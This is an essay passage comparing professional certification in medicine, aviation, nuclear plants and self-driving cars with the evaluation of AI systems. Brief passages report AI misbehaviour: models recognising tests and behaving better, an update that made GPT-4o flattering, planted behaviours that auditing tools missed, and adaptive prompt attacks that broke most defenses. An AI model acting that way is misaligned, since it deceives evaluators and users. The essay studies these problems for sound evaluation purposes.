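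Supervisors often decide on little evidence. For many smaller activities, the medical school in Utrecht lets students move to indirect supervision after two satisfactory discussions and two satisfactory brief observations. Four good results would be weak evidence about a stranger, but the school already knows a lot about its students. Customary minimums can also be too low. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of colonoscopy in which the customary minimum was 140 supervised procedures, but it took 500 before every trainee reached a 90 percent success rate. They also note that struggling trainees tend to advance by default when supervisors lack the evidence to justify failing them.

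Some residents graduate before their supervisors trust them with every part of the job. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, the share of graduating pediatric residents whom supervisors considered ready to work unsupervised ranged from 53 percent for behavioral and mental health to 98 percent for newborn care.

Close supervision protects patients but can hide how a trainee would manage alone. The ACGME requires residents to show, before they finish, that they can do common operations under indirect supervision. Yet Ochsner's *General Surgery Levels of Care* (2024), one American hospital's list, puts appendectomy and colonoscopy under direct supervision in all five years of residency. A senior surgeon in the room can leave the decisions to the resident, but the resident still knows that help is available immediately.

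### Line training for airline pilots

An airline pilot may qualify on a new type of jet entirely in a simulator. American rules then require the pilot to fly at least 25 hours of ordinary airline flights with a check pilot, usually a captain the airline has authorized to supervise others. Extra takeoffs and landings can replace up to half of those hours.

Some restrictions remain after this line training. Until a first officer has 100 hours on the type, an ordinary captain must handle takeoffs and landings in difficult conditions, such as poor visibility or a crosswind above 15 knots. A captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of the type needs better weather to land than an experienced captain. These limits use exact numbers as a proxy for something vague, a pilot's judgment.

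### Limits on fully licensed professionals

Airliners in the United States fly with at least two pilots. One flies while the other watches the instruments and calls out deviations, and automatic alarms warn both about terrain and other aircraft. These safeguards protect passengers from a pilot's mistakes much better than from a pilot's malice. In 2015, the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz waited for his captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out, and deliberately crashed the plane.

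Surgeons work with an anesthesiologist and nurses, who can question what they do. Many hospitals make this routine with a checklist, which the team uses to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after eight hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's checklist. But in 2014 Urbach and colleagues found that it fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent across 101 hospitals in Ontario, a difference that could have been due to chance. A checklist probably helps only where the team uses it to raise concerns.

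Reactor operators work under much more exact limits. Each American plant's license includes technical specifications, which set numerical limits on operation and list the equipment that must be working. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operators must shut it down. In a common American design, the reactor's coolant pressure is normally about 2,235 pounds per square inch, and the safety limit is 2,735. At about 2,385, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down by cutting power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core.

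Engineers can calculate how reliable such a system is. Suppose four sensors measure the pressure and any two of them can trigger a shutdown. The system then fails only if at least three sensors fail. If each one fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

If p is 1 percent, the system would fail to respond about 4 times in a million. The true rate could be much higher if one fault, such as a calibration error, disabled several sensors at once. But the calculation doesn't depend on the operator's motives.

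### How these limits affect the argument

The argument from licensed professionals assumes that society accepts grave risks from people whose motives nobody has specified. Society does accept such risks from reactor operators, but it also surrounds them with machinery that engineers have specified in great detail. Society trusts the operator and the shutdown system together, so the operator's license alone is weak evidence that it accepts such risks without formal definitions. An AI system with the same examination record but no comparable limits would not have the same precedent.

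Defenders of the argument can answer that the exact rules also depend on people. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules let a plant's staff depart from its technical specifications in an emergency if public safety requires it immediately, no permitted action is clearly adequate, and a licensed senior operator approves beforehand. The agency evidently expected its specifications to be incomplete, and it let someone whose motives it had never defined decide on exceptions. Operators can also mistakenly override automatic protection. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half of the core melted.

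Surgery is a better example for the defenders, because no automatic system stops a surgeon from cutting the wrong duct. Patients accept that risk largely because they trust the surgeon's training and the team's vigilance. So the weak conclusion, that justified trust doesn't always require a precise definition, still holds. But the reactor operator, who could do far more harm than a surgeon, works within the most exact limits. The precedent therefore gives little support for trusting an AI system on behavior alone if it could do as much harm as a reactor operator could.

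AI developers can build similar limits without defining alignment. A hospital could have ordinary software reject any prescription above a maximum dose, whatever the AI system recommends. Engineers might prove that no higher dose can get through. The proof wouldn't show that the drug was right for the patient, so the hospital would still need a reason to trust the system's choices within the limit.

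### Entrusting AI systems in steps

Some medical educators want to apply entrustment directly to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2025), including ten Cate, propose that medical schools decide task by task how much to rely on AI tools, for instance in screening applications. They would judge a tool by its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles).

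These definitions avoid the question of whether software cares about anyone. They also give less prominence to humility, which may matter more for an AI system than for a resident. Supervisors at level 3 depend on the trainee to call them, so a doctor waiting nearby offers little protection if an AI system doesn't recognize when it is out of its depth. Supervisors sometimes ask trainees what they would do if they didn't know what to do. Language models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behavior, so an examiner would do better to give the system cases it can't solve and count how often it asks for help.

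*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three stages for AI that works with patients' records. Fixed clinical rules remain at the core of the system in all three. In the first stage, the AI only flags cases where the rules' output doesn't seem to fit the patient. In the second, it makes recommendations, and a person reviews every one. In the third, it may act by itself in a few narrowly defined situations, still under supervision.

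Even the last stage of the proposal keeps a supervisor, so it has no equivalent of the surgeon's level 4. The proposal requires evidence for each step but doesn't say how much. Its authors, who include staff of the company healthPrecision, haven't tested it. A proposed "AI residency" and a prescribing pilot in Utah also begin with supervised work.

### Supervisors who stop paying attention

Supervision produces evidence only while the supervisor carefully checks the work. Careful checking gets harder to sustain as the system improves, because a reviewer who approves almost everything has less reason to look closely.

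Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied a similar problem in 2005. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, which suggests that some of the misses were hasty keystrokes. But letting people correct their answers didn't solve the problem with other kinds of images.

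Suppose the same rates applied to a doctor reviewing 10,000 AI recommendations. If 10 percent were wrong, 160 errors would get past the doctor. If 1 percent were wrong, 30 would. Patients would still be safer with the better system, but uncaught errors would fall by a factor of about five, not ten. The doctor would also record only 70 of the better system's 100 errors, so its recorded error rate would be lower than its true rate.

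People can also rely on a machine to alert them when something needs attention. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of a set of important events, compared with only 59 percent for students whose highly reliable aid failed to flag those events. Experienced doctors might do better than students, but they would have to stay attentive for years.

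This makes it hard to interpret one measure that Zabolotnii and colleagues propose, which is how often reviewers change the AI's output. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. They also propose having AI models screen cases first and send people only the doubtful ones. Reviewers would then see errors more often, which should keep them alert, but they would never see an error that the models had missed.

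Hospitals could measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors, as airports do when they project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the hospital would estimate that they catch 70 percent of errors, and that 70 recorded errors imply about 100 real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. The hospital would also have to remove each planted error before it reached a patient.

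### Certification after a model update

A record of supervised work is evidence about the system that produced it, and may not apply once that system changes. For doctors, ten Cate and Taylor recommend that entrustment expire if a doctor stops practicing an activity, and that a doctor who moves to a hospital with harder cases work under supervision again for a time. A developer's update can change an AI system's behavior overnight, while a doctor who changes hospitals keeps mostly the same habits.

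In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 percent for the March version to 51 percent for the June version, partly because the newer one was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test between its March and June versions. A user who had carefully checked the March version of GPT-4 would have had little warning of the decline.

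Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the people working with it perform worse. Suppose the old version got 200 of 10,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong, but 50 of those 150 are cases the old version handled correctly. Doctors who learned where the old version was weak may not check those 50.

*SCALES-AI*, a proposal for rating AI tools in emergency medicine education, calls for a new evaluation whenever the model, its prompt, its reference material or the relevant guidelines change, or when its performance drifts. It would allow full autonomy only on low-stakes tasks. Repeating all the supervised work after every update would be safest but could discourage developers from fixing known faults.

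American medical device law lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for changes whose effects engineers can predict, such as retraining an image classifier on data from a new scanner. Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because an update might change behavior that nobody thought to test.

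### Replaying the same cases

AI systems have a large advantage over residents in how they can be tested. A hospital can keep a fixed version of a model and give it the same case repeatedly, without the model retaining anything from earlier attempts. It can change one detail, such as the patient's age, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. It can also give the old and new versions the same 10,000 cases and have doctors examine every disagreement. These tests all require access to the old version, which a developer may withdraw.

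An AI can also be tested on far more cases than a resident handles in any residency. By the same 3/n estimate used for counting harmless models, a resident's 850 operations without a serious failure would rule out a failure rate above about 0.35 percent. If an AI had no serious failures in 100,000 replayed cases, the limit would be 0.003 percent, provided the cases are independent and resemble future work, and the examiners would recognize a failure.

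Replaying old cases works best for single decisions, such as reading a scan. If the AI would have asked a different question or chosen a different drug, the old record can't show how the patient would have responded. The model might also detect that an old record is a test. Hospitals can reduce this risk by running the model silently on current patients, with nobody acting on its answers. To learn how patients fare when doctors act on those answers, a hospital still has to start with a few closely supervised cases.

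## Certified crews in emergencies they had not practiced: Air France 447

Supervised practice and replayed cases both use situations that someone has already met. A professional with full authority will eventually face one that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in training or testing. Airline accidents show in unusual detail how certified people behave in such situations, because flight recorders store what the pilots did and said second by second.

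On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had working engines and three qualified pilots, and the false speed readings that started the emergency lasted only about a minute.

### The last four minutes of the flight

The French investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest while the plane cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The younger of the two copilots was the pilot flying, and the other was monitoring.

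An airliner measures its speed from air pressure in small forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. At 2:10:05, the measured speeds no longer matched, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the plane.

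The plane began to roll to the right. The pilot flying countered with large sideways movements of his control stick and also pulled the nose up. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and the climb reached 7,000 feet per minute. When the BEA later simulated the same seconds without his inputs, the plane gradually rolled to the left but its altitude barely changed.

At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speed readings. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

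A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning started at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, according to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), an earlier summary of the findings.

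At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took over the controls, but his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later. The angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees, and the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The stall warning then stopped, although the plane was deep in a stall, because the system was designed to treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot flying finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the right action seem wrong. No instrument showed the pilots the angle of attack directly.

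The plane hit the water at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall and so never tried to recover from it.

### What the pilots had trained for

The crew had strong formal qualifications. The captain had 10,988 flying hours and the copilots had 6,547 and 2,936. All three had valid medical certificates and had taken the required checks. Pilots could fail these checks, as the captain did in January 2007 at the end of his supervised flying on the A330. He passed a month later, after more supervised flights.

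All three had also practiced flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous two years, the pilot flying just four months before the crash. But the BEA found that neither copilot had practiced the unreliable-airspeed procedure or flying by hand at high altitude. In the thin air at 35,000 feet, a plane responds differently to the controls and has less margin before it stalls. The captain's record included a stall exercise at 33,000 feet from when he qualified on an older Airbus around 1990, but he was out of the cockpit when the emergency began. Air France also did not train pairs of copilots to work together without their captain.

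In the procedure for unreliable speed readings, pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust, which keeps the plane flying safely without a speed reading. The copilots recognized within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. Their training files correctly recorded that they had practiced it, but an examiner would also have needed to ask at what altitude and with how much warning.

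### How other crews handled blocked probes

The BEA asked whether a different crew would have reacted the same way. It studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s, a closely related model, had temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time. All the crews kept control, and apart from five deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

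Yet the investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure, even the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a partly overlapping set of 17 events, many crews thought the warning was inconsistent with other things they saw.

These flights are only weak evidence that most crews would have survived. Even 13 successes in a random sample would be consistent with a failure rate of about 20 percent, and this sample wasn't random. The BEA chose flights for which it had crew reports, so a crash with no survivors could not have been among them.

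The 13 flights show that ignoring the procedure was normal. Most of these crews seem to have avoided an accident because they disturbed the flight path very little while the probes cleared. An airline that looked only at outcomes would have seen no failures and missed a serious gap in its training, which it would have found by checking whether crews followed the procedure.

In 2003, both pilots of another A330 pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, much as the pilot flying did on flight 447. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. This suggests that a crew could survive the initial mistake if they believed the warning.

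### Experiments with surprised pilots

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) later tested whether pilots who can handle an emergency in a scheduled test can also handle it when it surprises them. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 18 airline pilots faced stalls, sudden wind changes near the ground and engine failures on takeoff, sometimes in the familiar form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. They responded well to the familiar versions, with little variation between pilots, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower, less appropriate and much more varied.

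*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) made a stricter comparison. Twenty airline pilots practiced stall recovery and then faced the same simulated stall twice, once with warning and once by surprise. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots that the practice was over and that the next part was about illusions of motion. They asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and triggered the stall while the pilot was looking away from the instruments. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

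The researchers checked four steps of the recovery procedure:

| Step | Pilots who met it when warned | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough to prevent further warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

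Across all rows, the pilots met 58 percent of the criteria when warned and 25 percent when surprised. No pilot did better when surprised. All of them recovered in both conditions, and they lost only about 12 percent more altitude on average when surprised, so the gap in following the procedure was much larger than the gap in outcomes. Landman and colleagues note that the short practice session didn't make the pilots fully proficient. Better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise.

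The Federal Aviation Administration had found similar problems in a larger group. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, describes a simulator test of 45 airline pilots who had already been briefed on stall recovery. The pilots thought they were flying a familiarization approach to an airport near Washington. At 2,100 feet, the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind within five seconds, and the plane stalled.

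All 45 pilots recovered from the surprise stall, but only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 held the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" while failing to do it, and his plane banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. After training, the average pilot performed well on an announced check. Surprise may not explain all of the difference between the two results, because the surprise stall came before the training. The procedure was also new, and for years pilots had learned to add thrust and lose as little altitude as possible.

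### Why announced tests overstate competence

To deal with an emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, identify it, and then act correctly. The chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(notice) × P(identify | notice) × P(act correctly | identify).

An announced test makes the first two factors almost 1, so it mainly measures the third. As an illustration, suppose a pilot notices and identifies a stall in time only 60 percent of the time, and then acts correctly 95 percent of the time. The pilot will score about 95 percent on announced tests but succeed about 57 percent of the time in flight. Surprise can also reduce the third factor, as it did for the pilot who knew what to do and couldn't do it.

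None of these pilots was trying to deceive the examiner. A test can mislead even when the candidate is honest, because the candidate knows what is being tested. Many AI tests have the same problem. For example, a question that names a patient's illness and asks for the right drug does not test whether the AI would notice the illness in a long and confusing record.

Less predictable training seems to help. In a later experiment in the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots practiced engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them didn't know. Ten practiced the failures in a fixed order and knew what was coming. The other ten had the same amount of practice, but with mixed failures, changing conditions and little warning. All 20 then faced a new combination, in which an engine lost power and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice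 landed on the runway. Of the ten with predictable practice, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

The difference is huge, but with 20 pilots the true effect could be much smaller. The test also came right after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. During practice, the pilots with varied training had taken longer to identify the failures, so an examiner who compared the groups then might have preferred the training that later did worse.

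### Three Mile Island and US Airways 1549

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The licensed operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the training of the Three Mile Island operators might have been adequate for normal operation but had not covered serious accidents well enough. Their simulator couldn't reproduce the combination they faced, a rising water level with falling pressure. Operators at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made a similar mistake in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned about it, but the warning never reached Three Mile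 Island. After the accident, American regulators required much more simulator training and testing.

Crews sometimes succeed well outside their training. On January 15, 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 at about 2,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from New York. The pilots had time for only part of the checklist for losing both engines, which was written for planes above 20,000 feet. They had never practiced a water landing in a simulator. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit before reaching that step on the checklist, which kept the flight computers fully powered. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck, and all 155 people aboard survived.

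No written test would have predicted this with much confidence, but the pilots had some advantages over the crew of flight 447. They knew at once that the engines had failed, so they could spend their time deciding where to land. They also had daylight, and boats were close enough to reach the passengers quickly. The Air France copilots had to work out what was wrong from false readings and a warning that stopped at the worst time. The two flights suggest that people improvise much better when they understand the problem, although two cases can't show how likely either outcome is.

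### The convictions of Air France and Airbus

A French criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. It found that both companies had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. It accepted that the companies had civil liability, as Bir (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped in 2023, but they appealed the acquittal and in November 2025 asked the appeal court to convict.

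On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problems were and had failed to inform airline crews properly. It found that Air France had failed to train its pilots for the emergency or inform them adequately. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros.

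The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The appeal court didn't rule out pilot error, but it considered the crew insufficiently prepared for such a complex failure. Madec said that the pilots had done as much as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

The BEA's comparison partly supports this reasoning, since crews at several airlines had also failed to use the procedure. That looks more like a fault in training than a failure by three individuals. But most of those crews didn't pull their planes into a long climb, so this crew's actions also mattered. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign blame, while the court had to decide whether the companies' negligence had caused the deaths.

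Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, and Air France gave no immediate reaction. A further appeal would concern points of law and could take years, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026), so the convictions may not be final, 17 years after the crash.

### Finding and repairing failures

Critics can fairly cite flight 447 against behavioral certification. The pilots had passed every required test and were human, like their examiners, but they still failed when a familiar problem appeared in unfamiliar conditions. An AI system whose abilities are more uneven than a pilot's could fail in many more situations, and examiners would have less idea where to look.

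Supporters can answer that the public never treated a pilot's license as a guarantee and accepted the risk, and that aviation authorities tried to fix what had gone wrong. Three months after the crash, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace most probes of the type that had iced up. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including several on pilot training. Schroeder and colleagues note that US airlines had until early 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls.

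This is a strength of the licensing system, but the record has limits. The new American training became compulsory almost ten years after the crash. Airbus and Air France already knew of earlier incidents, and the court convicted them partly for failing to act on that knowledge. Airliners rarely stall, so it is hard to measure how many crashes the new training has prevented.

AI developers could repair some failures much faster. Investigators took almost two years to recover flight 447's recorders from the seabed, while a developer can store a system's inputs and outputs and rerun the inputs the same day. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was off. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began restoring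 the previous version on April 28.

Three days is very fast by aviation's standards. But flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI removed the faulty version instead of having to fix it. A model that gave subtly bad medical advice might go unnoticed for much longer, since even the best tool in the AuditBench experiments often missed behaviors that researchers had planted.

Developers also need to know whether a repair works beyond the cases that prompted it. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompts designed to make language models misbehave. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. This is a harsher test than ordinary use, and harsher than bad weather is for a pilot, because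 the attacks were tailored to each defense. But the original results had still overstated how well the defenses worked, much as practicing announced stalls can overstate how well a pilot will recover from an unexpected one.

A large improvement on a test can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's training against covert actions also made models more likely to reason about being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. A pilot who has just learned stall recovery may also do well because the instructor announced the stall, and an airline can check this by surprising the pilot with a stall later.

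Examiners of AI systems could borrow Landman and colleagues' design by giving a system the same fault twice, once clearly described and once hidden in a long piece of ordinary work, and comparing the results. After the developer repaired the system, they could repeat the comparison with faults the developer had never seen. A regulator who saw a large gap would know that even an excellent examination score is a poor guide to how the system will handle an emergency.

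## Driving tests and road statistics for autonomous vehicles

An examination only samples a candidate's work, so a regulator might prefer to let a machine do the job and count its failures. Self-driving cars are a good test of this approach because they have covered hundreds of millions of miles without a person at the wheel, and governments keep detailed records of human driving for comparison.

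Suppose a learner drives 20 miles in a road test, which is longer than most tests, and makes no serious errors. The calculation is the same as for counting harmless models. If p is the chance of a serious error in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), and setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a learner drives 20 miles without a serious error, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on their error rate at 3/20, or 0.15 per mile, with 95% confidence. The test therefore shows only that the learner makes serious errors less often than about once in 7 miles. Almost every new driver is far better than that, but examiners know this from long experience with people, and the 20 miles add very little to that knowledge.

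### The distance needed without that experience

An examiner who knew nothing about the candidate would have to get all the evidence from driving. The same formula gives the distance:

n = −ln(0.05)/p.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 275 million miles, about 14 million times the length of the learner's test. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

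It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars had 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it, and about 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. In 11 billion miles, the fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. Over shorter distances, chance could easily hide such a difference.

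The required distance changes with the human death rate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the agency estimated a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the same months, because the council also counts deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash.

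| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death to match it | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 11.3 billion |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 11.2 billion |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 12.1 billion |
| National Safety Council, first half of 2026 | 1.12 | 267 million | 11.0 billion |

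The last column assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The half-year rates are not quite comparable with the full-year rates because American roads are usually deadlier in the second half of the year.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Computer scientists had faced the same problem with aircraft software. Aviation engineers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to confirm this rate would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years.

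In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by combining less reliable programs. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 10 billion hours. But the programmers may have made the same mistake, and showing that the two programs almost never fail together would take as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

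Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, using Bayes' rule. If an assessor begins with every failure rate equally plausible, and a system then runs for t hours without failing, its chance of running another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

The system therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. The same formula works for miles. After a perfect 20-mile test, an examiner who knew nothing else about the learner would give even odds that the learner could drive another 20 miles without a serious error. To be confident that a system is extremely reliable, an assessor also needs strong evidence from other sources, such as how engineers built it or how similar systems have performed.

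Researchers including Strigini later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such evidence with a record of operation. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles. The assessor doesn't have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. In the simplest version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some engineering target ε, and the method assumes the least favorable possibility consistent with that statement. If the car meets its target, its rate is exactly ε. If it misses, its rate is barely above the acceptable rate p, where the problem would be hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is acceptable is at least

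θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Take NHTSA's latest rate of 1.02 as acceptable, and a tenth of it as the target:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 560 million |
| 50% | 321 million |
| 90% | 81 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence needs no road miles, which is close to how examiners treat a human learner. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs slightly more miles than the simple formula gives, because the method allows for the possibility that the car is only slightly worse than human drivers. Most of the disagreement between assessors will be about θ, the starting confidence. A developer who claims 90 percent must justify it with evidence about the design, the simulations and the engineering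 process, and another engineer may reasonably conclude that the same evidence supports only 50 percent.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Its published differences imply roughly these counts:

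| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The top row is the least certain, because it depends on three crashes. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent, probably in part because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

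The human benchmark comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of these crashes that are not reported to the police. This adjustment is reasonable but favors Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

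Comparing the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, is more debatable. Waymo defends this as the way to measure its effect on current safety, and says nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. The choice matters a good deal for deaths, because roughly 30 percent of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, according to Potter. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, the death rate without those crashes would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 420 million miles without a death to match it.

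Waymo did this analysis itself, but its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data to check the results. The crash reports come from filings that federal regulators require, so Waymo can't leave out a crash without breaking the rules. In a separate study, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars. The insurance data are a useful second source, but neither study is fully independent because Waymo worked on both.

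Waymo also acknowledges that its cities get little snow and that it can't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to a snowy rural road, but they seem unlikely to account for a fivefold difference in injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

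### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and the rule of three supports this. At NHTSA's latest national rate, human drivers would have about 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average would have a 6 percent chance of having none, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the usual 95 percent standard.

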